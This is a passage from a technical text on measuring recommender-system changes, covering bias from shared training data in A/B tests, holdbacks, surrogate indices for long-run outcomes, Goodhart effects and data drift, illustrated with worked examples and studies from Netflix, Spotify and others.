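Suppose item A gets 0.10 clicks per showing and item B gets 0.15. The old algorithm, trained only on its own data, shows B 20% of the time and averages 0.110 clicks per showing. The new algorithm explores more, learns that B is good, shows it 70% of the time and averages 0.135. In a test that splits users equally, both algorithms train on one shared log. This gives the old algorithm far more data about B, so it shows B half the time and averages 0.125.

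| | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each running alone | 0.110 | 0.135 | 0.025 |
| Test with shared data | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.010 |

The test misses 60% of the gain, and adding users would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Brennan and colleagues derive a general formula. Let g(x, y) be the benefit that algorithm x gets from learning on data produced by algorithm y. With an equal split, the bias is approximately

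½ × [g(old, old) − g(old, new) + g(new, old) − g(new, new)].

In the example, the old algorithm gains 0.030 more from the new algorithm's data than from its own, while the new algorithm learns equally well from either. The bias is therefore −0.015. It would be positive if instead the new algorithm relied on the old one's exploration.

They also simulated a service with 100 users and 1,000 items, adding ten new items in each of 100 periods so that there was always something to explore. After ten periods of random recommendations, they compared pairs of algorithms, including two kinds of collaborative filtering. In the worst cases, sharing data exaggerated an algorithm's take-up rate (how often users chose to consume an item) nearly tenfold. The error often shrank as the algorithm's share of users grew, which suggests that it had been benefiting from the other algorithm's exploration. The bias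 may be much smaller on a service with years of logs, because its algorithms have less to learn during a test.

The field evidence comes from a 25% test on a large recommender that assigned whole countries to one version or the other. The new version recommended recently published content more often. During the test, engagement with recent content was higher in control countries whose users shared more interests with users in treated countries, but there was almost no such relationship among treated countries. Leakage through the shared training data would produce this pattern. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after correlation is not rigorous proof. It also does not show how much the leakage changed the measured gain.

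Assigning whole countries, or other clusters of similar users, to one version reduces the bias, because users are then affected mostly by others with the same version. But it also makes the estimate less precise. By Brennan and colleagues' rough rule, assigning a million users in 100 equal clusters could make the standard error 100 times as large as assigning them individually. That is close to the worst case, in which everyone in a cluster behaves alike. Clustering also works less well the more users in different clusters like the same things. In the simulation, it reduced bias less than the other two remedies tested, separating the training data and separating the catalogue.

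### When a test favours the worse algorithm

In the example, the test understates the gain but still picks the right algorithm. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) worked out when shared data would reverse the ranking of bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and learn from the results.

A shared test can overrate an algorithm that explores too little. Such an algorithm may settle on a poor option when it runs alone, but in a shared test the other algorithm's exploration corrects that mistake, so the first can come out ahead without exploring more itself. The test still correctly ranks an algorithm that explores too much, because that algorithm wastes showings on poor options whether it runs alone or in a shared test.

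One of their simulations has two options, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. A "greedy" algorithm tries each once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the better option fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the algorithm chooses the worse option forever and loses an average of 0.6 successes per choice. Its expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of users.

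If a second algorithm keeps exploring and shares its data, the greedy algorithm soon learns about the better option. Li and colleagues proved that the greedy algorithm's expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing. In simulations with 10,000 runs, the greedy algorithm did worse than either of two standard exploring algorithms when each ran alone, but better when they shared data.

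The same thing could happen at the two-item service. Suppose it replaces B each month with a new item that is just as good. On its own, a greedy version that never tries unfamiliar items would show only A and get 0.100 clicks per showing. An exploring version that picks at random on 10% of showings would get 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.1475, ignoring the time it takes to learn. In a shared test, the greedy version would learn about each new item from the other group and get 0.150. The team would launch it because of the 0.0025 gain and then lose almost a third of its clicks.

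The theorems give a reason to distrust a test in which the new version explores less than the old one. They can't be used to predict how often real tests go wrong, because they cover only algorithms that start with no data and offer every user the same choices.

### Separate training data

In a data-diverted test, each algorithm trains only on records from its own group. This removes the shared feedback but leaves each algorithm with less data. If halving the data lowered the new algorithm's click rate by 0.005 and did not affect the old one's, the measured gain would be 0.020 instead of 0.025.

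Unequal groups are worse, because in a 5% test the new algorithm would have one nineteenth as much fresh data as the old one. The usual remedy is to compare two groups of 5%, each with its own log, and leave the other 90% on the old version outside the comparison. This gives both algorithms the same amount of data, but it nearly doubles the variance compared with using the full 95% as the control group. Neither algorithm has as much data as it would after launch, so the test can still be biased if one of them depends more on data.

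Keeping the groups separate also takes engineering work. Li and colleagues note that a team may need to keep separate counts of likes and train separate neural networks for each group, while running many tests at once.

Separate logs can also prevent a model from learning a false pattern. This can happen when the model is trained on both versions' combined data and one version chooses items using information that the other ignores, as in the earlier log that did not record which users were keen. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) shows in a simulation how a shared log can make this error persist throughout a test.

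A compromise is to share only some records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) does this for advertising auctions, where a model chooses an advertisement and decides how much to bid. The new model trains on a record from the old one only if the two would have made similar choices. In the simulation, the models disagreed about the best advertisement in 80% of the old model's records. Oh and colleagues measured how far each resulting policy was from one trained on data from a full deployment, where zero means identical.

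| Training data for the new model | Distance from full deployment (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| All records from both models | 6.61 |
| Its own records only | 0.80 |
| Its own, plus the old model's where both chose the same advertisement | 0.51 |

Most of the improvement came from separating the data. The filter then recovered a useful 22% of the old model's records.

The live test covered one advertiser on one exchange for three days, to limit lost revenue. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, which was trained while it handled all the traffic. It was 9.73 for the model trained on all records, 10.74 for the model trained on separate records, and 20.02 and 24.94 for two filtered versions. These results favour filtering, but one interval ran from 10.78 to 131.49, and the reference model was frozen, so it could not adapt if the market changed.

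Data-diverted tests can also measure the benefit of exploration. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, collected separate logs with and without exploration at a large short-video service. They trained the same kind of model on each log and served both models without exploration, so that any difference came from the data. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploratory log, and its advantage kept growing over three months. An ordinary test would mostly have measured the immediate harm from exploration, because both groups' models would have learned from the same data.

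### Splitting the catalogue as well

Even with separate training data, both groups see the same items. If exploration in one group makes an unknown video popular, users in the other group may see it too. A user-corpus co-diverted test prevents this by assigning both users and items to groups and showing each user only items from their own group.

The experiment has to include the same proportion of items as of users. If 5% of users explored the entire catalogue, each item would get only a twentieth of the exposure it would get after a full launch. Su and colleagues therefore gave 5% of users access to 5% of the items, and often kept all of a creator's videos in the same group.

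The treatment reserved some places for new and little-known videos. Once a video had attracted enough positive responses, it competed without this help. The number of videos that then received more than 100 positive responses within a week rose by 119%, and the number with more than 1,000 rose by 59%. Over three months, the number passing much higher thresholds rose by about 50%, so exploration also found videos that became very popular.

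These figures count successful videos, and an increase in that count doesn't by itself show that users benefit. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This supports the claim that a larger supply of good videos helps users. It also shows the main drawback of co-diversion, which shrinks the catalogue and so makes the service worse for everyone in the test. If the new algorithm is better at using a large catalogue, the test will understate its advantage.

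In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, co-diversion reduced the bias in the measured gain more than the other designs did. But when users' tastes formed distinct clusters, it gave the most biased estimate of one algorithm's take-up rate.

A team may also choose a share of users that doesn't quite match the share of items in the test. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test at Google that gave 6% of user traffic access to a tenth of the new videos, so each video would get about 60% of the exploration traffic it would get at full scale. Engagement fell by only 0.05%, but the loss could differ with more exploration.

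### Switching the whole system

A switchback experiment puts everyone on one version for a block of time, then on the other. Only one version runs at a time, so the groups cannot affect each other, but one block can still affect another. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) distinguishes carryover, where an earlier version affects current results, from anticipation, where a future version does. In a recommender, carryover can come from the training data, from items that became popular under the previous version, or from users who saw a product last week and bought it today.

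Suppose the effect of each switch takes a day to appear, and the versions alternate every two days. Each block, whether new or old, then contains one day at 0.110 and one at 0.135, so the measured gain is zero. With ten-day blocks, the new version would average 0.1325 and the old version 0.1125, for a gain of 0.020. But a 60-day test would have only six blocks, so one holiday or popular release could distort the result.

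*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) explains that switching less often reduces the bias from carryover but generally increases noise. Statistical tests can help choose the block length by detecting how long carryover lasts. They give only a lower bound on that duration, because a small test may miss weaker effects that last longer.

Switchbacks suit a system that quickly returns to normal better than one that keeps learning. They also expose every user to a version the team has not yet approved, which Brennan and colleagues consider impractical for services like the one they studied.

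### Staged rollout

Most teams prefer to increase the new version's share gradually, for example from 1% to 5%, 25% and 50%. This limits the damage if the new version is bad, but the groups can still affect each other. At each stage the bias is the measured effect minus the effect of a full launch, and it can change as the share grows.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, argue that small tests usually favour the old version. The old version runs in nearly normal conditions, while the new one has to work with training data, popular items and creators that have all adapted to the old one. At Roblox, a gaming platform, a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in two tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards, possibly because creators had redesigned their images for it. Changes to ranking algorithms also did better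 after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao do not give the size of these differences or explain how they measured the later gains, so other changes over time might account for some of the gains. Facebook's notification policy, which improved as it learned from its own data, is a similar case.

They recommend including a stage with equal groups and comparing the measured effect at different shares. This comparison is useful but easy to misread. In the symbiosis example, suppose the old algorithm's benefit grows in proportion to the new algorithm's share of the data. The measured gain would then be 0.0235 at 5%, 0.010 at 50% and −0.0035 at 95%, although the true gain is 0.025 throughout. The smallest test is the most accurate because the old algorithm benefits least. At Roblox, by contrast, the new version apparently needed a large share to show its full benefit.

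To detect reversed rankings, Li and colleagues propose that the team investigate if the total reward across both groups falls as the apparently better algorithm gets more traffic. In the greedy example, the average reward would rise from 0.14875 with equal shares to 0.14975 with a 90% share for the greedy version, as long as the remaining 10% still explored enough. This check might therefore miss the problem until exploration had almost stopped. It also compares different periods, so a holiday could cause a false alarm or hide a real one.

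### Holdbacks after launch

A feature holdback, like the one for Google Discover's stale-article filter, withholds a single change from a small random group of users after launch. A cumulative holdback withholds all the changes launched over a period, so it measures their combined effect.

Adding up the results of separate tests is a poor substitute for a holdback. Spotify's *holdout group* points out that such tests miss interactions between features launched at different times and effects that build up slowly. The winner's curse also inflates the sum, which *MUSE* (2025) attributes to counting only statistically significant experiments.

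Suppose 20 changes each have a true gain of 0.1% and a standard error of 0.1%, and the team launches those whose estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. On average, it will launch about three changes, with estimates that add up to 0.84% and true gains that add up to 0.34%. A cumulative holdback avoids this overestimate because it compares new users' outcomes after the team has chosen which changes to launch.

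A holdback also reverses the problem that Zheng and Zhao describe. Nearly everyone now has the new version, so creators and training data have adapted to it, and the old version runs in unfamiliar conditions. The holdback therefore gives a good measure of how the new version performs at full scale, but it may not show what the service would be like if nobody had the new version.

### Netflix's cumulative holdback

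*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day test that Netflix ran on 8,559,252 subscribers from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was before the test. The treatment group had the version that Netflix continued to update for most subscribers.

The updates included new model designs and training procedures, new reward-function weights for user actions such as plays and ratings, specialised rankers for parts of the interface, and new input features. Netflix had tested each change separately before including it.

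| Outcome | Evolving system compared with frozen system |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

These gains are small but not trivial for a mature system. Another Netflix study estimated that going back to the main algorithm from ten years earlier would reduce days with a play by 4%, so two months of updates produced a gain about a twentieth that size.

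The updates also changed what people watched. Aridor and colleagues divided titles by popularity into the top 5%, the bottom 50% and those in between. Recommendations and plays shifted from the top group to the middle one, with little change at the bottom. A concentration index, the sum of each title's squared share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, so this system did not narrow the way Amazon product recommendations did under the collaborative reward.

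The evidence on quality is mixed. Users gave 0.57% more positive ratings and finished 1.3% more titles, counting a title as finished after as little as 15 minutes of viewing. But they rated a slightly smaller proportion of titles positively and watched a slightly smaller proportion for at least 30 minutes. Total hours divided by total plays also fell, by about 0.25%. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their first choices. After allowing for this, they could not determine whether users were better matched with titles.

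The test can't show how much each update contributed. A total of +0.37% could come from four equally useful updates, or from one worth +0.60% and another worth −0.23%. An update that helped when Netflix tested it alone could also have become useless once a later one had the same effect. To measure each update's contribution, Netflix would need further groups, each missing one update. Testing every combination of ten updates would take 1,024 groups.

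The holdback is therefore strong evidence that the programme as a whole increased viewing, but it gives little support for launching any particular change to the reward.

### Size, duration and the ageing of the old version

A holdback has to be large enough to detect the combined gain. Suppose the standard deviation of viewing hours across users equals the mean. The holdback would then need about 314,000 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5% gain, even with a much larger comparison group. That is 1% of a service with 31 million users, but 5% of one with 6 million. Eppo's *A/B Testing* therefore warns that 1% is usually too small for companies without Facebook's scale, and advises them to skip the holdback if they cannot run a larger one.

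Most product teams on Facebook's main app hold back 1% to 5% of users for six months, measure the combined effect, then release that group and start another, according to Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*. Long tests of single features are less common. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) found at least seven platforms that run some of these tests for three months or more, but most decisions rely on extrapolating from shorter tests.

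*SQR* (2018), LinkedIn's framework for staged rollouts, reports that most long holdbacks end without anyone learning anything from them. It recommends them only when the team has a specific question, such as whether users need time to discover a feature or whether a large gain in a financial forecast will last.

The old version also gets worse over time if nobody retrains it. Suppose its click rate falls from 0.110 to 0.100 over ten weeks, while the new version's stays at 0.135. The measured gain grows from 0.025 to 0.035, but the extra 0.010 comes from the old version's decline, not from the new design. Retraining the old version avoids this, but a 1% holdback may produce too little data to train on, and using everyone else's data brings back symbiosis bias.

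Holdbacks can interfere with other tests, too. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that act on connections between users and are switched off for any connection that includes someone in the holdback. If a random 20% of users were held back, even a small test of such a feature would create only 80% of the intended difference in exposure between its groups, so an uncorrected analysis would understate the effect.

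A holdback also denies some users the benefits of the new version. If the two-item service had a million showings a day, a 1% holdback would lose about 15,000 clicks in 60 days. That loss may be reasonable if the team learns whether the launch worked. A holdback is harder to justify if the old version has a security flaw or recommends harmful material that the new one filters out. The team should then give the fix to everyone, even though the holdback can no longer measure its effect. The team should also decide before the test begins how much harm would end it early.

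## Whether a short-run gain lasts

In its first week, the new policy in the running example gets 0.135 clicks per showing, against 0.110 for the old one. Suppose that people who see B most of the time tire of it, and after two months click it on 8% of showings instead of 15%. The new policy then gets 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.086 clicks per showing. A one-week experiment would have measured a 23% gain, but after two months the new policy would be 22% worse than the old one, whose users see B too rarely to tire of it.

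Most experiments end too early to show whether a short-run gain lasts. *Evaluating for the long term*, published in August 2026, reports the conclusions of a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They said that experiments usually run for three days to three months, while companies judge themselves by the quarter or the year.

### Effects that fade and effects that grow

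A novelty effect is an early response that weakens as people get used to a change. In a Pinterest test that ran for more than a year, notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. The workshop's participants agreed that such effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data.

Other effects start small. Participants estimated that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, only 28% of it appears in the first two weeks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook test of a mostly chronological feed. Time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

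In these cases a short test gets the size of the effect wrong but its direction right. An effect that later reverses is more serious, because the team would then launch something harmful.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is a short-run measurement that a team uses to predict a long-run effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. The analyst takes past data that include both the short-run measurements S and the long-run outcome Y, along with earlier characteristics of each person X, and estimates

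index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average long-run outcome among people with those measurements and characteristics. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the new experiment and compares the two groups' averages.

Suppose each extra click in the first two weeks is associated, in past data, with 0.02 more active days in the third month, and each extra return visit with 0.5 more. If a new policy adds 3 clicks and 0.1 return visits per user, the index predicts a gain of 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 active days.

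Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years. The method depends on three assumptions.

1. There is no confounding. Random assignment ensures this for the experiment's effect on clicks and visits. It does not ensure it for the link between clicks and later activity in the past data, where people with more free time may both click more and stay longer.

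2. The surrogates fully mediate the effect, so the change affects the long-run outcome only through the things the team measured.

3. The relationship transfers. A given number of clicks and visits must predict the same later activity in the new experiment as in the past data.

Nobody can test the second assumption until the long-run results arrive, because the experiment has no long-run outcomes yet and the past data include no users who had the new version.

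When mediation fails, a surrogate paradox can occur, in which a change improves the surrogate and the surrogate correlates with better outcomes, but the change makes the outcome worse. Suppose a policy adds 10 clicks per user by showing item C, the video with the misleading title, and the index predicts 0.2 more active days. If disappointed users also lose trust in the service, and that reduces active days by 0.5, the true effect is a loss of 0.3 days.

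Confounding alone can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Pandora, a music service, ran a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements. Researchers compared the long-run effects measured in the experiment with estimates from ordinary user data. Many of the estimates were biased, and some had the wrong sign.

### Training a policy on the surrogate

If the assumptions hold, a team can safely train on the index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) proves that every policy then has the same value under the index as under the long-run outcome, so the best policy for one is also the best for the other. If mediation fails, the estimated effects can be biased even with unlimited data. For choosing between two options, it is enough that the index gets the direction of the effect right for each kind of user.

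Training makes both conditions harder to meet. A policy trained to maximise clicks will learn whatever raises clicks, including methods that were rare or absent in the past data. One workshop participant called this "metric gaming". For example, activity on day 7 may have predicted activity on day 60 in past experiments because people who liked the service came back. A team could raise activity by sending everyone a notification on day 7, but this would not make anyone like the service more.

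A launch also makes the assumptions less likely to hold because it is permanent. The policy is still choosing what users see in the third month, and a surrogate measured in the first two weeks can't capture how those later choices affect them.

### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) provide the most reassuring evidence in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They studied tests of personalisation algorithms at Netflix with 1,098 arms in total, each arm being a group of users with one new version. They used 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. They call this early reading of the long-run outcome itself an "auto-surrogate". The prediction and the full 63 days of data led to the same conclusion (significantly better, significantly worse, or neither) about 95% of the time.

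That figure overstates how well the surrogate performs. About 79% of the arms showed no significant effect after 63 days, so a rule that always predicted no effect would have agreed 79% of the time. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that the 14-day prediction found no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, so the prediction and the 63-day result could have agreed in at most 92.5% of them.

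Precision and recall are more informative. Of the arms that would have launched under the 14-day rule, 79% were also significantly positive after 63 days (precision). Of all the arms that were significantly positive after 63 days, 65% would have launched under the rule (recall). So for every 100 changes that would launch after the 63-day test, using the 14-day rule instead would mean missing 35 and launching about 17 others that would not qualify at 63 days. None of these extra launches was significantly harmful at 63 days.

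Zhang and colleagues argue that running more tests makes up for what shorter tests miss. A team would need about 53% more two-week tests than two-month tests to get the same total gain, and the shorter length could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the earlier ones and that their gains add together.

Some of the agreement comes from the design. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, and both readings come from the same users, so they share some random variation. If a change raises viewing by 0.5% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.1% for the next seven, the 63-day average still shows a gain of 0.03%, even though the change reduced viewing for most of that time.

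### When the direction reversed

The workshop's participants mostly thought that reversals were rare and that publications exaggerate how common they are because they make interesting stories. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they could not find a single experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other. Small reversals would seldom meet that standard, though, because both results would have to be significant.

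The participants said reversals are more common with aggressive monetisation in games, some pricing tests, and changes to the quality or relevance of content. The last of these matters most for recommenders.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook withheld some quality filters from a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity overall after two years |
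| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdback after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

In the first case, the filters against clickbait and against pages built mainly to show advertisements had the largest effect. A team that trusted the one-month result would have removed them. The Bing experiment in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) suggests that rewards that count activity can mislead, because people may search more when they can't find what they want.

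The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The one-month Facebook figure comes from a leaked internal document, and the two-year result and the YouTube figures come from books. The table gives no size for any of the later results. Facebook's filters may have changed over the two years, so the comparison may not be between two fixed versions.

There is still good reason to expect reversals in this area. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that engagement measures immediate appeal. Immediate appeal is a good guide to the quality of jokes and pictures, which people can judge at once, but not to the quality of factual claims. If honest publishers choose the most attractive true headline, while dishonest publishers choose the most attractive headline whether or not it is true, the most attractive headlines will be false more often than the average headline. Users who learn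 this may click less or leave.

Cunningham cites several internal Facebook analyses in which popular posts were of lower quality, but warns that such correlations can mislead. If a ranker penalises poor content, only the most engaging poor content reaches users. Quality and engagement will then be negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they are unrelated across the whole catalogue. This selection effect does not bias the long experiments.

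Even a long test of activity doesn't measure everything an operator may care about. According to Cunningham, showing people less abusive, hateful or hyper-partisan content often reduces long-run retention. An operator that wants less of this content for other reasons would have to accept that loss, and couldn't use a surrogate for retention to justify the change.

### From typical changes to trained policies

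Reversals can be rare overall but much more likely for some launches. Suppose 2% of all product changes reverse, and all of those are among the 10% of changes that affect content quality. A change that affects content quality then has a 20% chance of reversing. A policy trained on clicks or watch time belongs in this group because it can change the quality of everything users see, and its reward overrates misleading items such as C.

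The Netflix result applies here in part. The study tested personalisation algorithms, which are much closer to a new policy than a change of button colour is. But it compared versions that engineers proposed, and did not test what happens when training directly optimises for a high 14-day score.

The harm from such a search depends on how often the surrogate makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. Optimising the measure does little harm when the errors are normally distributed, but it can be counterproductive when their distribution has heavier tails, which make extreme errors more common.

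For example, suppose that true gains and the surrogate's errors are both normally distributed around zero with the same standard deviation, which we use as the unit of measurement. A candidate with a measured gain of +3 then has an average true gain of 1.5, and one with +10 has an average of 5. If 1% of candidates instead have errors that are typically ten times as large, the candidate at +3 still averages about 1.5, but the one at +10 averages only 0.1, because a score that high almost always comes from a huge error. Ordinary product changes rarely reach +10, but a policy trained for long enough might.

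At Netflix, the differences between the 14-day predictions and the 63-day results had heavier tails than a normal distribution. Pooling tests of different sizes can produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that there were occasional large failures.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why a policy can improve early in training and get worse later, as in the earlier shift from A to B and then to C. If the proxy and the true reward point in broadly the same direction, the first training steps usually raise both. Once no steps that raise both remain, further training may raise only the proxy.

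The Netflix evidence is therefore most useful when a team judges a policy by a metric other than its training reward. For example, if the policy maximises clicks, the team could judge it by days active in the first two weeks.

### Learning from partial outcomes at Spotify

Spotify has tried to make the reward itself more long-term. It ranks podcasts that are new to a user by

chance of a first listen × expected active days over the next 60.

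A show scores 0.3 if 10% of people try it and those people then play it on 3 days. A show that 6% try and then play on 8 days scores 0.48, so it ranks higher despite attracting fewer first listens.

A new show has no 60-day results, so *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) predicts them from the listening data available so far. Its model learns from past shows how listening on each day relates to listening on later days. If people discovered a show a week ago, the model uses their first seven days of listening to predict the remaining 53, and it updates the prediction daily as more data arrive.

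In a simulation with 200 shows and real listening records, choosing shows by whether people returned on the second day did badly throughout. Waiting for full 60-day results did about as badly until day 60. The new method did nearly as well as a hypothetical system that knew every outcome immediately. It lost most of this advantage when the researchers removed what it had learned from past shows, so it depends on new shows behaving like old ones.

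The live test covered hundreds of millions of users over two months. The control group's recommender also aimed at 60-day listening but had to wait for complete results.

| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | Up nearly 30% | Slightly down |
| Active days over 60 days | Up more than 50% | Up 7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | Up more than 50% | Up more than 10% |

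This is strong evidence because Zhang and colleagues at Spotify waited for the real 60-day outcomes instead of reporting predictions. A team that judged the shelf as a whole by first listens would have rejected the better version. The results cover one shelf on the home page and don't extend to the third month. They count only listening that began on that shelf, so some of it may have replaced other listening on Spotify.

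This system replaces each prediction with the real outcome within 60 days, which limits how long an error can last. A fixed surrogate index, by contrast, can stay wrong until somebody runs another long experiment.

### When the recommender learns from the change

An effect can also last because the recommender keeps learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a week-long campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until each user had received one.

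Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and total use by 2.18%, both failures by the campaign's own goal. After the boost ended, total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for about six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. A one-week test would have overstated the lasting gain in total use by at least a factor of two.

Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to retraining. The videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated, and it then showed these users more entertainment. Over the next eight weeks, game recommendations rose by 3.9% and book recommendations fell by 2.4%. The changed feeds support this explanation but don't rule out a change in users' habits, because people who had started staying up later would also have given the recommender different data. A third group whose recommender wasn't trained on the campaign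 data would have distinguished the two explanations.

The size of the effect is a reason for caution. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in late-night use, receiving one raised that use by about 93% among the people the boost reached. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that rolling back a policy immediately undoes its effects.

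### What to do when waiting is impossible

A sensible first proxy for a long-run outcome is its short-run version, such as days active in the first two weeks. The workshop's participants found that more elaborate indices seldom beat this proxy by much and are harder to explain when they change. The proxy works less well for rare events, such as travel bookings, and for radically new products.

The team can then check its decision rule against past experiments that ran long enough to show the real outcome. A decision rule is a fixed procedure for turning test results into a launch decision, such as "launch the version with the most clicks". In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) judge each rule by the total long-run gain it would have produced.

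The obvious calculation is biased, because users who happen to click a lot also tend to stay. A group with more of these users by chance will look better on both measures. If each version launches whenever its surrogate rises, the rule's true average return is proportional to

C/√(V + v),

where C is the covariance between the true effects on the surrogate and on the long-run outcome, V is the variance of the true effects on the surrogate, and v is the variance of the sampling error in those effects. The naive calculation replaces C with C + c, where c is the covariance of the sampling errors.

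Suppose V and v are both 1. A good surrogate with C = 0.5 and c = 0 has a true score of 0.35, and the naive calculation gives the same value. A clickbait measure with C = 0.1 and c = 0.6 has a true score of only 0.07, but the naive calculation gives it 0.49, so it ranks first. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help. The remedy, as when picking the best of many candidates, is to use separate data, here by applying the rule to a random subset of each experiment's users and measuring the long-run outcome in the rest.

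Netflix used this method on 123 past tests and estimated that a new rule would raise cumulative long-run gains by 33%. It adopted the rule, but the 33% figure doesn't measure how the rule performed on new tests.

Past tests are a useful guide only if they resemble the new change. A surrogate that worked for notifications may fail for ranking. Teams also tend to stop very harmful tests early, so their long experiments contain few examples of large losses. A team about to launch a reward-trained policy should look first at its own past changes to content quality, even if it has only a few.

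The team should also require more evidence when a reversal would do more harm. Suppose a policy raises activity by 0.4% after a month, but a reversal would turn that gain into a 1.2% loss. With a 2% chance of reversal, the expected long-run effect is a gain of 0.37%. With a 20% chance, the gain is 0.08%, and above 25% it becomes a loss. For a riskier change, the team can launch but keep a holdback for six months or more, and have people rate the quality of what the policy promotes in the meantime. YouTube's result took between three weeks and three months to change direction, so a holdback that ended after the first month could have missed the reversal.

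## Drift, and how to tell it from reward hacking

The sixth premise of the launch argument is that the world stays similar enough to the data. Suppose B is a song that goes out of season, and its click rate falls from 15% to 8% for everyone while A's stays at 10%.

| | B at 15% | B at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| New policy | 0.135 | 0.086 |

The ranking reverses because the new policy shows B 3.5 times as often as the old one, so it loses 0.049 clicks per showing while the old policy loses 0.014. The policies tie when B's click rate is 10%.

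Estimates can miss this even when the log runs up to launch day. If B's click rate fell steadily from 15% to 8% over the month the log covers, it would average 11.5%, and IPS would on average estimate 0.1105 for the new policy and 0.103 for the old one. The new policy would therefore look 7% better than the old one, although by launch day it would be 10% worse.

### Four kinds of drift

The mix of users may change. In the earlier example, a fifth of users mainly wanted A and were worse off under the new policy. If that group grows past 44% of users, the old policy becomes the better one, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

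The catalogue may change. If B's licence expires, both policies can show only A and the new one's advantage disappears.

People may respond differently to the same item, as in the table above.

The policy may also cause the change itself. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this performative drift and all other drift intrinsic. Performative drift overlaps with the other kinds, since a policy can change who comes back, what creators make and how people respond. The policy also changes the training data immediately. On launch day, B's share of new records jumps from 20% to 70% even if no user has changed.

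The kind of drift affects what a team should do about it. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, simulated streams of labelled records and retrained a model after each alarm. When the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 on one type of stream. When only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. The second result applies to a recommender only if the policy already treats different users appropriately. The two-item policies ignore who the user is, so a change in the mix of users can make one of them the wrong choice.

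### Checking an estimate against time

A team can test its estimates for drift before launch by splitting the log into periods. It estimates the new policy's value from weeks 1 to 4, compares that with an estimate from week 5 alone, then moves forward a week and repeats. If the later estimates are repeatedly lower by more than their standard errors, the policy's value is falling.

This has to be done with importance weights. The old policy rarely shows B, so a change that ruins the new policy would barely affect the old policy's click rate. Forecasts of that rate are therefore a poor check, even though they need no weights and have little noise.

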